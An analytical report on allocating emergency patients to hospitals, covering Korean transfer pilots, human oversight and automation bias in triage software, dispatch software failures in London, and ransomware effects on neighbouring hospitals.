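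The health ministry and the fire agency assessed the pilot themselves. *Key to success of emergency patient transport pilot* (Lee, 2026) gives the main results. In Gwangju, a group that officials named the "Final Landing Team" linked the on-call doctors of six emergency institutions with ambulance crews and the situation room. It handled 27 delayed cases, about nine a month. The published results do not include how long those patients waited or what happened to them.

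In a pilot in North Jeolla, crews using a shared digital system to send patients' details and ask about admission took 8 minutes 40 seconds on average to select a hospital, 3 minutes 15 seconds (27%) less than in the same months of 2025. A reduction of three minutes is plausible and would be useful for a stroke patient. But the pilot had no control group, and hospitals were probably shorter of staff in the spring of 2025 than a year later, because many of the junior doctors who resigned in 2024 returned only in September 2025. Crews might have found hospitals faster in 2026 without the pilot. A comparison with provinces that had not yet changed their rules would have helped separate the effect of the pilot from that of staffing.

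The situation rooms received an average of 41 requests a month for help choosing a hospital, up from five a month in 2025. Crews did use the service, though they may have asked for help with patients they would previously have placed themselves. Crews also supported 45 transfers between hospitals by waiting at the emergency entrance to take the patient onwards. This is quicker for that patient, but it leaves the area with one fewer ambulance in the meantime.

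The government also said that average daily deaths in the region fell during the pilot, according to 헤럴드경제, a business newspaper. It gave no figure and did not specify the comparison. If it compared spring with the preceding winter, deaths would probably have fallen even without the pilot.

Emergency doctors object that a designated hospital may be unable to treat the patient. Compulsory designation can also harm other patients. If a department is holding its last place for someone already on the way, an order to admit another patient can displace that person, who never appears in the transfer statistics.

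Officials replied that the concerns about forced designation "did not materialize". They did not report how often a situation room used the power. If situation rooms used it only a few times in three months, the pilot was a weak test of routine use. A better test would record every designation, whether the hospital could give definitive treatment, and what happened to the patients already waiting there.

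### The national rollout

In June, the ministry extended the approach to Daegu and the neighbouring province of North Gyeongsang, with different rules in each. In Daegu, if none of the six emergency centres accepts a severe patient, the patient goes to a designated hospital, and the search moves to other regions only if that fails. In North Gyeongsang, ambulance crews choose the hospital, and control rooms step in only when there is a delay.

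In July, the government announced that regions could designate hospitals in advance by severity and disease, with the largest centres concentrating on severe patients, 이데일리 reported. By 10 August, 16 cities and provinces were revising their guidelines, according to 헤럴드경제. Busan, Daegu, Ulsan and North Gyeongsang had finished theirs and were using them, and the ministry wanted the rest to finish by September. The fire agency expected to run the system nationwide from September, according to 이데일리.

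That deadline has passed, but there seems to be no published confirmation that every region met it. 이투데이's *응급환자 중증도 따라 적정 병원 이송* (2026) reports that on 1 October a government committee was still discussing whether to recommend that regions set backup destinations in advance and take patients who need specialist care directly to specialist centres. The committee also discussed having hospitals rotate on-call duty, which would create coverage that better matching alone cannot. The hospitals' roles were due to change again on 1 November, when new three-year designations took effect, according to The Asia Business Daily.

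Regions are also building their own networks. 서울신문's *전남광주특별시 전지역 응급실 연계⋯‘생명망 하나로 3대 전략’ 추진* (2026) describes a plan to link all 59 emergency rooms in Gwangju and South Jeolla, which have merged into one administrative region, through a single control centre. Busan has arranged for 12 institutions to take poisoning patients in turn. Busan Metropolitan City reports that crews found hospitals faster in the first half of 2026 and took fewer of these patients out of the region, even though cases rose. An agreed order prevents crowding and duplicate requests without prediction, but it is easiest to set up for a single condition that many hospitals can treat.

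A case in October shows the limits of better coordination. The Korea Times' *Woman airlifted 240 km to give birth* (2026) describes a woman in Pyeongtaek, south of Seoul, whose waters broke before 35 weeks of pregnancy. She had gestational diabetes, and her baby was breech and would need newborn intensive care. Paramedics contacted about 18 nearby hospitals before a university hospital in Changwon, in the far south, agreed to take her. A helicopter flew her there in about an hour, instead of an estimated four by road, and mother and baby were reported healthy.

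This single case does not show that the rollout failed. The province around Pyeongtaek was not among the four regions that had finished by August, and the helicopter coordination worked well. Asking all 18 hospitals at once would have found Changwon sooner only if the list had included it, since the refusals came from the surrounding area. If no closer newborn intensive care place was available, no method of asking would have found one. In 2024 an emergency doctor, Kim Chan-gyu, similarly told The Asia Business Daily that three or four hours of calls to hospitals nationwide often failed to find a place.

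Regional plans can also conflict with each other. South Jeolla relied on Gwangju's hospitals during the pilot, North Chungcheong has a new arrangement with Andong in North Gyeongsang, and Daegu looks outside its region as a last resort. Each plan is sensible for its own region, but when several regions are full on the same night, they may all turn to the same neighbour, which may itself be relying on one of them. Preventing this requires a national record of the hospital places already promised under regional plans.

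### Hospital command centres

Some hospitals have tried to improve their internal coordination by opening command centres, rooms where managers and clinicians sit together with live displays of beds, emergency patients and expected discharges. Bradford Royal Infirmary, in the north of England, opened one in 2019.

A command centre can settle competing claims inside the hospital, such as when the emergency department and the operating theatres both need the last intensive care bed. But it cannot assign a patient to a neighbouring hospital's bed, so even a clear improvement at Bradford would provide little evidence about coordination between hospitals.

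### Distributing patients after a disaster

After a bombing or mass shooting, all these conflicts arise within an hour or two. The natural response is to send casualties to the nearest large hospital, which can overwhelm it while other hospitals wait for patients.

Over-triage makes the problem worse. Suppose that a bombing leaves 16 critical patients and that four nearby hospitals can each treat four of them in the first hour. That is enough if the crews identify these patients correctly. If the crews also label 16 less seriously injured people as critical, each hospital receives eight patients and must work out which four to treat first. A system that distributes casualties must therefore account for triage errors as well as free beds.

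An allocation system also has to allow for patients it didn't assign. After the Las Vegas shooting in October 2017, many of the wounded arrived in private cars. Sunrise Hospital received more than 200 patients, about twice as many as the city's highest-level trauma centre. A system that counted only ambulances would have kept showing space at Sunrise long after the hospital had filled up. Staff at each hospital entrance would need to report arrivals every few minutes, when they are busiest.

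Most research on software for distributing casualties uses simulated disasters. Real disasters are rare and differ greatly from one another, so a trial like MADLAD is hardly possible. Exercises with real hospitals and volunteers playing patients can at least test whether reports arrive and whether crews follow their assignments.

### What simulated dispatch conversations test

Language models can simulate emergency calls cheaply. *DispatchMAS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses one model to play a caller and another to play a dispatcher who follows protocols for 32 kinds of complaint. Callers may be bystanders, frightened relatives or people who speak the dispatcher's language poorly. Four physicians rated 100 simulated calls. The dispatcher contacted the right other services in 94% of them, told the caller to ring back if necessary in 97%, and gave at least some advice in 91%. Separate ratings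 of how helpful the advice was were mostly high.

DispatchMAS tests one conversation at a time, so it does not test coordination between assignments, although it is described as a "multi-agent" system. The dispatcher can ask for the police or fire service, but language models made up the replies, so no service was busy. No two callers competed for an ambulance, and no hospital was full. Response times were also simulated, based on the number of turns in the conversation. Li and colleagues propose the system mainly for training dispatchers and testing protocols, and the physicians' ratings give some support for those uses.

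To test coordination, the simulation would need many simultaneous calls, a fixed number of ambulances and beds, and a map of free beds that goes out of date. Researchers could then measure the total harm to patients and compare it with the total under an optimiser given every call in advance. Even a small version, with nine ambulances and three hospitals, could show whether nine copies of the same model all send their patients to the emptiest hospital.

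## Human oversight: when a doctor or dispatcher can change the decision

Officials who introduce an allocation system usually promise that a person stays in charge. That promise can refer to any of five powers:

| Power | What its holder can do | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Nothing happens until they agree | The regulating doctor in Minas Gerais, who chooses the hospital before a patient moves |
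| Review | Check a decision, sometimes after it has taken effect, and report a mistake | A senior doctor or auditor |
| Veto | Block an assignment, but not choose another | The receiving hospital, in Minas Gerais and under Daegu's SAVE-R |
| Override | Replace the score or assignment with their own | The dispatcher in the Swedish MADLAD trial |
| Appeal | Ask somebody else to decide again | The bedside doctor, or a family that goes to court |

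Letting hospitals veto a placement protects them more than the patient. In Busan, up to 14 hospitals refused a student, and nobody overrode the refusals to make one of them accept. An appeal works only if the person appealing knows what the system decided and why.

The bedside doctor in Minas Gerais can only appeal for a higher priority, by sending new test results and arguing the case. The regulating doctor has more power, but the state has not specified whether that includes overriding the score.

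### Is a system safe because a doctor reviews every case?

Minas Gerais defends Core-MG partly on the grounds that a regulating doctor reassesses every request. This makes the system safe only if the doctor:

1. knows something relevant that the score leaves out
2. has time to think about it
3. has the authority to act on it
4. is not swayed by the number on the screen.

The bedside doctor knows the most about the patient, but the regulating doctor has the most authority, so the argument depends on how much information they share.

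A regulating doctor who reads only the form has little more information than the software. Even reviewers who have met the patient may add nothing, as in the Mount Sinai study of hospital admissions. Triage nurses there identified 64.8% of the patients who were later admitted, and the model identified 70.8%, according to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service. Learning to predict admission from records is easier than learning to decide who should go first, so these results do not show that nurses' judgement is useless for triage.

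People and software can make the same mistake. Lee and colleagues describe an analysis of cardiac arrests that a Danish program missed. Common reasons were misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports that the patient was breathing normally, and language barriers. A dispatcher who hears that the patient is breathing normally may well be misled too. Review is more useful when the reviewer has another source of information, such as a video call or a conversation with the bedside doctor.

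### How much time each request gets

Core-MG received about 4,500 requests a day in its first month. If the state had 30 regulating doctors on duty at all times, they would have 30 × 24 × 60 = 43,200 minutes a day between them, or 9.6 minutes per request.

The figure of 30 is an assumption, because the state does not seem to have published the actual number. In January 2026 it was recruiting for only three immediate vacancies at the new centre, plus a reserve list, according to Agência Minas' *Saúde prorroga inscrições para médicos reguladores em Minas Gerais*. In March the state said it planned to have more regulating doctors, but gave no figure. Each advertised job is for 24 hours a week, so three doctors would cover only 72 of the 168 hours needed to staff one post around the clock. Doctors who were already in the service or were hired in other ways must therefore do most of the reviewing.

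The table shows how the time depends on the number of posts. The second column applies if every doctor works 24 hours a week and takes no leave.

| Posts staffed around the clock | Doctors needed | Minutes per request | Minutes per look, if each request needs two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 30 | 210 | 9.6 | 4.8 |
| 60 | 420 | 19.2 | 9.6 |

With 9.6 minutes per request, a doctor may have time to read a clear request and agree with it, but probably not to also ask for a missing test, phone the bedside doctor and find a hospital. The real figure would be lower, because requests arrive unevenly and doctors cannot be busy every minute. If they spend 80% of their shift on requests, they have 7.7 minutes for each.

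The increase in requests matters as much as the staffing. The same 30 doctors would have had about 17 minutes for each request at the old system's volume of 2,500 a day.

Doctors could spend less time on routine requests and more on difficult ones. If they gave 80% of requests four minutes each, they would have 32 minutes for each of the rest. The obvious way to identify routine requests is by severity score, but a patient whose severity the score underestimates would then get the shortest review, despite most needing a careful one. A random sample of low-scoring requests should therefore get the long review too.

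### Authority on paper and in practice

The state's recruitment notice describes the regulating doctor as a "health authority" for access to care, which suggests considerable formal power. But the software can make that power hard to use. If the screen always sorts patients by score, a doctor who wants to prioritize a low-ranked patient has to find them far down the list and then justify the exception. The receiving hospital can still refuse the patient.

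Staff may also fear blame for overriding the score, because a doctor who does so and is wrong has to defend a personal decision instead of pointing to the protocol. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* surveyed nurses at nine emergency departments in Shanghai who had used an AI triage system for at least three months. Nurses' willingness to use the system was linked to how risky they thought it was and how safe they felt speaking up at work (psychological safety). The survey measured intentions at one point in time, so it does not show whether nurses who feel safer override the system more often or more accurately.

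### When dispatchers ignored the software

The clearest evidence that people do not simply obey software comes from Copenhagen. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested a program that monitored emergency calls between September 2018 and December 2019. Every second, it recalculated the probability that the caller was describing a cardiac arrest. When the probability crossed a threshold, a random draw determined whether the dispatcher saw an alert. Dispatchers could ignore the alert, but if they accepted it, they had to send an ambulance and a doctor immediately.

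| | Alert hidden | Alert shown |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests analysed | 336 | 318 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 90.5% | 93.1% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.70 min | 1.72 min |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 61.9% | 64.8% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. If the dispatchers had followed every alert they saw, they would have recognised the 22 arrests they missed and spotted the others about 20 seconds sooner.

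Dispatchers had good reason to be sceptical, because 82% of the alerts were false. The software also gave no explanation for its predictions, so a dispatcher could not easily tell a good alert from a bad one. Across both groups, following every alert would have caught 54 more cardiac arrests but sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, about 28 for each extra arrest. This 2.7% increase may be justified for a condition that kills within minutes, but it would be harder to justify in a district with one ambulance left.

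The trial also had little room to show a benefit. Blomberg and colleagues planned it to detect an improvement of ten percentage points, but the dispatchers already recognised 90.5% of the arrests without help. That rate was high because the analysis included only arrests that the software had detected, which were also easier for people to recognise. Dispatchers recognised only 77.5% of all cardiac arrests in the calls the software processed. The results are roughly compatible with anything from a slight drop in recognition to a gain of seven percentage points.

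Speech recognition has improved a great deal since 2019, and a modern program might well produce fewer false alerts. However, the Copenhagen software already detected cardiac arrests better than the dispatchers did, and they did not trust it. The researchers concluded that they should have trained the dispatchers more.

### Nurses who agreed with the software

A more recent US study, led by the emergency doctor Andrew Taylor, examined software that shows triage nurses a recommendation for every patient. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* covered 174,648 visits to three emergency departments and compared the 180 days before each department introduced the software with the 180 days after.

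*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on the costs, describes how the software uses a patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint and medical problems to predict three outcomes: death or intensive care, emergency surgery, and admission to hospital. The software converts these predictions into a recommended triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Within seconds, the nurse sees the level with an explanation in ordinary language, and is free to choose a different one.

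After the change, nurses rated 35.4% of patients as low urgency (levels 4 and 5), up from 23.9%. The share at level 3 fell from 48.8% to 39.7%, and the published counts imply that the share at the two most urgent levels fell from 27.3% to 24.9%. Patients' median stay fell from 311 minutes to 292, and the researchers attributed about 16 minutes of that reduction to the software. Several of the follow-up's authors work for Danaher or Radiometer, which make medical diagnostic equipment.

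*What if AI ran ER triage?*, a news article on the study, reports that nurses who often agreed with the software did better than the software alone, while those who often disagreed did worse. This doesn't show that nurses should agree more often, because the researchers cautioned that the nurses with high agreement may simply have had better clinical judgement.

Suppose, for example, that the software is right about 80% of patients, and that two nurses who never see its output are right about 90% and 60%. If each has to choose between "urgent" and "not urgent", and their errors are unrelated to the software's, the better nurse will agree with it 74% of the time and the worse nurse 56%. As in the study, the nurse who agrees with the software more often is more accurate than it and the other is less accurate, even though it influenced neither of them. Telling both nurses to follow the software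 would improve the worse nurse's decisions but harm the better nurse's.

The researchers could separate these explanations by checking how accurate each nurse was before using the software. If the nurses with high agreement were already more accurate, less of the difference is due to the software.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation, or to miss a problem because the software raised no alarm. In allocation, the second error may be more dangerous, since a patient with a reassuring score attracts no attention.

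Newer work on emergency care has raised concerns about automation bias more often than it has measured it. Lee and colleagues call for training and safeguards against it in dispatch centres. *An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice* describes a pilot in a Jordanian hospital where nurses worried about it, particularly with patients whose culture affects how they present their symptoms. No published experiment seems to have measured it among dispatchers or regulating doctors. In the MADLAD trial, dispatchers followed the score almost as often when the model's confidence was low as when it was high, which may be a sign of automation bias.

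Even a reviewer who thinks independently will change some correct scores by mistake. Suppose the software scores 1,000 patients and is wrong about 100 of them:

| Reviewer | Wrong scores corrected | Correct scores made wrong | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Careful | 60 | 45 | 85 |
| Defers to the score | 20 | 9 | 89 |
| Overconfident | 60 | 90 | 130 |

Suppose software scores 1,000 patients and gets 900 right. A careful doctor who corrects 60 of the 100 wrong scores but spoils 45 of the correct ones reduces the errors only from 100 to 85. An overconfident doctor, who spoils 90 correct scores, leaves patients worse off than if nobody had reviewed the scores. At this accuracy, review reduces errors only if the doctor is more than nine times as likely to fix a wrong score as to spoil a correct one. That threshold rises as the software becomes more accurate, which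 makes it harder for review to help.

The distribution of errors matters as well as their number. The doctor who defers leaves 80 of the software's mistakes in place, twice as many as the careful doctor. These may repeatedly affect the same groups of patients, such as those from hospitals without a laboratory. A doctor's mistakes are more likely to be scattered, though doctors have their own prejudices.

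A health service could measure automation bias cheaply. It could give one group of regulating doctors 40 past requests with scores, eight of them deliberately wrong, and give a second group the same requests without scores. If the first group did worse on those eight, the difference would show how much the wrong scores had affected their decisions.

One safeguard is for doctors to enter their own grade before they see the score. Software can then compare the two and flag the case for a closer look when they differ. This takes longer, and dispatchers would probably lose some of the time they saved in MADLAD. The safeguard seems more practical for intensive care requests than for ambulance calls.

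### Ways to design an override

An override should make it easy to correct a dangerous mistake without making the ranking meaningless.

The most urgent case is a patient whose condition suddenly gets worse. The bedside doctor could raise the patient's priority at once, and a regulating doctor could review the change within, say, half an hour. If a suitable bed opens every four hours on average, the chance of one opening during that half-hour is about 12%, and a patient who had to wait for the review could miss it. Raising the priority first could give the bed to someone who doesn't need it, but it is the better choice when most doctors' claims that a patient has worsened are honest.

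Less urgent disagreements still need an answer. If the bedside doctor believes a patient deserves a 10 and the score is 6.8, the software could pass the case to a senior doctor, who phones the hospital. At 4,500 requests a day, sending 5% to a 15-minute call would take about 56 hours of doctors' time, or a little over two posts staffed around the clock. Sending 20% would take more than nine posts, so the service would have to reserve calls for large disagreements.

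New test results should also bring a patient back to a doctor's attention. If requests wait an hour and a half on average, as the state reports, about 280 are in the queue at any moment. Checking each one every hour, at three minutes each, would occupy 14 of the assumed 30 doctors. Doctors would spend far less time on reviews if they were alerted only when a result changes the score substantially or falls outside a safe range. The alert should show what has changed, such as a fall in blood pressure since the last review, because a doctor who sees only a new number has to read the whole file again. An alert based on the results themselves would work even if the score was stuck, as Molina's family said hers was.

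Doctors should record why they override a score. They could choose from a short menu of reasons, such as wrong data, an outdated score, a clinical sign that the form does not cover, or a local problem like a closed road. These records can help identify what the score is missing. But if doctors have to explain only their disagreements, agreeing becomes the quickest way to clear the queue. Asking them to explain a small random sample of agreements too would make this less tempting and show whether they had read the file.

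Lowering a patient's priority deserves more caution than raising it. If a doctor wrongly raises a patient's priority, staff at the receiving hospital will soon notice, but a patient whose priority was wrongly lowered stays in the queue, where nobody may look again for hours. A second clinician should therefore confirm any downgrade, including one the software recommends. One model in the review by Lee and colleagues was more accurate than call-centre specialists (60.8% compared with 47.6%) and over-triaged fewer patients, but it under-triaged more (8.1% compared with 6.7%).

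The time needed for a second opinion seems manageable in an emergency department. In the US study, low-urgency ratings increased by about 58 a day across the three departments. A second nurse spending two minutes on each extra patient would need roughly two hours a day in total, though the departments would first have to identify which ratings were downgrades.

### Inflated claims and how to catch them

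If bedside doctors can freely raise a patient's priority, some will exaggerate how urgent the case is. They may mean well, because they are responsible for the patient in front of them and never see the one who loses the bed. Suppose two hospitals, North and South, each have 50 patients waiting for 20 intensive care beds, and 10 patients at each are truly urgent.

| Who marks patients as urgent | Beds for North | Beds for South | Urgent patients who get a bed |
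|---|---|---|---|
| Both hospitals report honestly | 10 | 10 | 20 of 20 |
| North marks all 50 of its patients | about 17 | about 3 | about 7 of 20 |
| Both mark all their patients | 10 | 10 | 4 of 20 |

The last two rows assume that the beds go at random to patients marked as urgent. North gains seven beds by exaggerating, so South's doctors have a strong reason to do the same. Once they do, neither hospital has gained any beds, and 16 urgent patients go without one. The same problem arises with ambulance diversion.

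Unrestricted overrides also favour assertive doctors. A senior specialist who knows people at the coordination centre may get a patient moved up with one phone call, while a junior doctor on a night shift in a small town may not even ask. The state wanted a common order of priority partly to end this kind of influence.

Allowing overrides and auditing them is better than limiting each hospital to a fixed number. A limit would prevent mass exaggeration, but it would leave a small hospital with too few overrides on the night of a bus crash. Lee and colleagues recommend that dispatchers keep the final decision and that services document the software's output, any override and the outcome so that others can check them.

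An audit could compare how often each hospital raises patients' priority with how often those increases were justified. A hospital that makes many increases with little justification is probably exaggerating. If most of its increases are justified, the score probably underestimates how urgently its patients need care, perhaps because the hospital cannot do the necessary tests. The auditor should judge each increase by what the doctor knew at the time. A patient who recovers quickly after a transfer may have been in real danger and may have recovered because of the early bed.

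Override records can show whether doctors override the score more often for some patient groups than for others who are equally ill. These records include only patients whose doctors overrode the score, so the auditor also needs a random sample of patients whose priority nobody changed.

A small hospital makes too few overrides in one month for an audit to judge it reliably. If half of its 20 overrides in a month seem justified, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points. With 100 overrides over five months, it falls to about ten. Punishing doctors for a single month's results would be unfair and would discourage honest requests for help. If a hospital's claims keep failing the audit, the service could require a second doctor's signature there, while still letting other hospitals raise a patient's priority immediately.

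## System failure: faulty launches, outages and fallback

A system failure affects everyone in the queue at once, unlike a single wrong decision, which staff can override. The software may stop, slow down until staff cannot keep up, or lose track of which ambulances and beds are free. If it stops, staff know to switch to the fallback, the procedure used when the system is down or cannot be trusted. If it loses track of ambulances, it can keep producing assignments that look normal, so staff may not know to switch.

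### London, October 1992

In 1992 the London Ambulance Service covered 6.8 million people and received 1,300 to 1,600 emergency calls a day. Call-takers wrote the details on paper forms, and dispatchers chose an ambulance using radio reports and a box of forms showing where each vehicle was. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) describes what happened when the service replaced this method with software.

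The new system tracked each ambulance's position automatically, and crews pressed buttons in the vehicle to report whether they were free. If the software found an ambulance within 11 minutes of the patient, the call-taker could accept the proposal and send the ambulance. Dispatchers handled the other calls.

The service had tested parts of the system in separate divisions of the city while staff still chose the ambulances. At 7 a.m. on 26 October, it switched to the full system across London. Managers removed the paper backup, separated dispatchers from the radio operators they used to work with, and required staff to use only the ambulances that the software proposed. The system still had 81 known faults, two of which the service classed as severe.

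The software needed almost perfect information about every vehicle, but did not get it because of radio black spots, overloaded channels and crews who pressed the wrong button or took a different vehicle. Even a low error rate matters at this scale. If each job needs three status reports and 3% of reports fail, about 9% of jobs leave a wrong record. At 1,500 jobs a day, that is about 130 wrong records a day for a fleet of 305 emergency ambulances. Dispatchers had previously corrected such errors by radio and on paper, but the new arrangements made this very difficult.

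As the morning got busier, the errors multiplied in several ways:

1. The software sent two ambulances to one patient, or a distant ambulance when a nearer one was free. This left fewer ambulances for the next patient.
2. With fewer ambulances nearby, the software had to search further away, which took longer.
3. When a record didn't make sense, the software displayed an exception message for staff to resolve. Unresolved messages generated more messages, and the growing list slowed the system and pushed older messages off the screen. Staff cleared the list at one point to speed things up, which probably left more patients without an ambulance.
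4. Patients who already had an ambulance reappeared in the waiting list if the crew's status reports were incomplete.
5. People whose ambulance had not come called again. The average time before anyone answered the phone peaked at about ten minutes, so new callers waited too.
6. Frustrated crews were more likely to press buttons in the wrong order or take another vehicle, which created new errors.

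When unresolved messages generate more messages, the system can seem under control until shortly before it collapses. Staff coped at 7 a.m., when there were few calls. If each unresolved message generates g more on average, 100 initial messages eventually become 100 / (1 − g). The total is 200 when g is 0.5 and 1,000 when g is 0.9, and it grows without limit once g reaches 1.

Managers blamed unusually high demand, but on both days the ambulances carried fewer patients than the October average. Most of the extra calls were repeat calls caused by the failure. After the inquiry team adjusted for these, the number of calls was only 6% above average.

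On the afternoon of 27 October the service went back to printing out calls and having staff choose the ambulances. This worked reasonably well until shortly after 2 a.m. on 4 November, when the system froze. Three weeks earlier, a programmer had accidentally left in code that used up a little memory every time an ambulance went out. The backup server did not take over, because the supplier had set it up only for the paperless version and nobody had tested it with printers. Staff listened to the call recordings to make sure they had not missed any calls, then worked on paper. Few people were calling at that hour, so there was little disruption.

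Press reports linked the October failure to 20 deaths, and Digital Health's *London Ambulance IT down for five hours on NYD* later gave a figure of 30. The inquiry team reported that coroners had considered 26 cases since November 1991 and had not blamed the ambulance service for any of the deaths. No coroner's finding supports the figures of 20 and 30, but this does not prove that the delays harmed nobody, especially as the team reported only four months after the failure.

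### New Year's Day 2017 and later outages

London's dispatch software failed again on the busiest night of the year. London Ambulance Service's *Report on the New Year's Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017) traces the fault to an upgrade 18 months earlier, which had stopped the database from properly emptying its store of deleted records. Under heavy use, the process that managed this store used all the system's capacity. By 12.30 a.m. the software was too slow to use.

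Staff switched to paper forms and a card index with the same triage questions, but this method could not keep up with New Year's Day demand. The service usually gets more than 2,500 calls between midnight and 6 a.m. that day, compared with 700 to 800 on an ordinary night. Neighbouring ambulance services were busy too and could offer little help, so other agencies answered 494 of the calls. According to the BBC's *IT fault led to new year London ambulance delays, report finds*, some calls went to Scotland, one rang for nearly 25 minutes, and some people waited up to seven hours for an ambulance.

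Technicians restarted the system within 90 minutes, but normal service took another four hours to resume because staff had to copy the paper records into the computer while new calls kept coming. Victor Bede, who had fallen and hit his head in the street, seems to have needed help during this period. Cooper (2017), in *Man dies after ambulance service computer crashes on New Year's Eve*, reports that someone called for him at 2.18 a.m. and gave up after nine minutes without getting through. An operator called back, but paramedics took almost 50 minutes to arrive, and he died. The inquest heard that the wait was "unacceptable", but that alone does not show that a faster ambulance would have saved him.

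The same paper method, inadequate on New Year's Eve, worked well on an ordinary morning four months later. On 26 April 2017 the service switched to paper overnight to install an upgrade, found that the upgrade had not fully worked, and returned to the previous version. Staff stayed on paper until 1.30 p.m. with no measurable delays.

Such outages are common enough to plan for. London had ten unplanned outages between December 2013 and November 2016, or about one every four months, though eight of them caused no reported problems.

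A fallback that relies on telephones will not work if the fault that stops the main system also cuts off the phones. In October 2026, the dispatch system in Oakland, California, froze and the centre also lost its phone lines and internet, according to Police1's *Calif. dispatch center forced to reroute calls amid technical issues* (2026).

In Vermont, officials took a shared dispatch and records system offline on 17 November after learning of a security threat. Solsaa (2026) reports in *Emergency responders turn to pen and paper during cyberthreat-related outage* that the system was still down in early December and that the state hoped to have a temporary replacement by the end of the year. Most of the known effects concern the police. One police chief said that responses were no slower but officers knew less about the incidents they were going to. Staff may find it much harder to rely on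 paper for six weeks than for one night.

### Ransomware and neighbouring hospitals

Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation's data until the victim pays. In May 2021 it disabled the records and imaging systems of four San Diego hospitals that handled roughly a quarter of the county's inpatients. The outage lasted about four weeks, and ambulances had to go elsewhere.

Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023), in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, measured the effect on two nearby hospitals that the attackers had not touched:

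| | Four weeks before | Four weeks of the attack | Four weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency visits per day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Ambulance arrivals, total | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Median wait for a treatment room | 21 min | 31 min | 23 min |
| Patients who left without being seen | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |
| Ambulance diversion in the county, median hours per day (all hospitals added together) | 27 | 47 | 31 |

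(The paper labels the ambulance figures as means, but they must be four-week totals.)

Ambulance arrivals rose by 35% compared with the month before the attack. Emergency visits were probably rising anyway, since they stayed higher after the attack than before it. Ambulance arrivals were still 29% above the average of the months before and after, a large increase for hospitals whose own computers were working. Stroke patients did not wait longer for a scan, so the hospitals seem to have protected some of their most urgent patients.

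Patients in cardiac arrest did much worse. *Ransomware Cyberattack Associated With Cardiac Arrest Incidence and Outcomes* (Pham, Loo and colleagues, 2024) covers the same two hospitals. Among patients whose hearts had stopped before they arrived, 4 of 10 survived with good brain function in the month before the attack, 1 of 22 during it, and 5 of 12 afterwards. The fall is too large to dismiss as chance, but the patients may have been different. Patients whose heart rhythm responds to an electric shock usually have the best chance of survival, and they made up 21% of cardiac arrests during the attack, including those inside the hospitals, compared with 40% in the other two months. The researchers also lacked complete data on journey times, so they could not tell whether diversion had caused the deaths.

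Larger studies find smaller effects on neighbouring hospitals. In California, emergency visits at nearby hospitals peaked at just over 7% above normal in the third week after a ransomware attack, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Hospital ransomware attacks spike volumes at nearby EDs, study finds*. The attacked hospitals lost up to 16% or 17% of their patients and took as long as eight weeks to recover.

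Patients inside an attacked hospital are also at risk. Using claims from Medicare, the US insurance programme mainly for older people, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay found higher mortality among patients who were in hospital when an attack began. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of a 34% to 38% increase in deaths in hospital, or 69 to 76 extra deaths among Medicare patients between 2016 and 2021.

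The length of the disruption probably matters a great deal. The WannaCry attack on England's health service in 2017 lasted less than a day. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients per day that week. Dameff and colleagues note that the study found no difference in mortality.

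An allocation system can make an attack worse if it keeps displaying the last bed count that the attacked hospital sent. Each hospital's data should therefore expire after a set time. The system also needs to spread diverted patients across several hospitals, since the nearest one will otherwise receive most of them. This is harder in rural areas, where the nearest working hospital was four to seven times as far from an attacked hospital as in urban areas, according to research in the review by Straw and colleagues.

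### One system for every hospital

Centralisation need not increase downtime. If 13 regional systems each fail for ten hours a year, each region loses ten hours, just as it would if a single central system failed for ten hours. A central system may fail less often, because the state can afford better engineers and backup equipment.

But when a central system fails, every region loses service at once, so no neighbouring region can take over the work. At the 4,500 requests a day that Minas Gerais reported for Core-MG, a six-hour outage would hold up about 1,125 requests, compared with about 87 if one average region's system went down. If staff could then handle 20% more requests than were arriving, they would need 30 hours to clear the backlog.

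One bad update can still disable every regional centre at once if they all run the same software. Installing updates in one region first reduces that risk, but it leaves the other regions exposed for longer to any security flaw the update fixes.

The loss of local knowledge is harder to reverse. Regional staff who have spent years finding beds by phone know which hospital will answer at 3 a.m. and which surgeon covers two towns. Once their centre closes, they take other jobs, and new recruits may never have placed a patient without the software. Keeping one experienced person on duty around the clock in each of 13 regions would take 91 people working 24 hours a week. Paying some former staff to keep the contact lists up to date and join regular exercises would be cheaper.

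London's inquiry team agreed that dispatch software was justified but doubted whether running the whole city as one area was worthwhile. They recommended leaving that step until last.

### Safer launches

The inquiry team proposed rebuilding London's system in stages over up to four years. Software would first take the calls and print them out, then show dispatchers where the ambulances were, and only later suggest which one to send. Call-takers would send ambulances themselves only after everyone trusted the suggestions.

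Launching in one region at a time also limits how many patients a fault can affect, and Minas Gerais' health council had asked for a version of this. However, the service must then maintain two systems for months or years, and it risks duplicate claims on beds near the boundary between them.

Launching in stages helps only if the service fixes the problems found in one stage before starting the next. London's trials revealed slow screens, missing status reports and wrong vehicle positions months before October 1992, but the project went ahead. In March the service's systems manager reported that the communications software was failing almost daily, but the report never reached the board.

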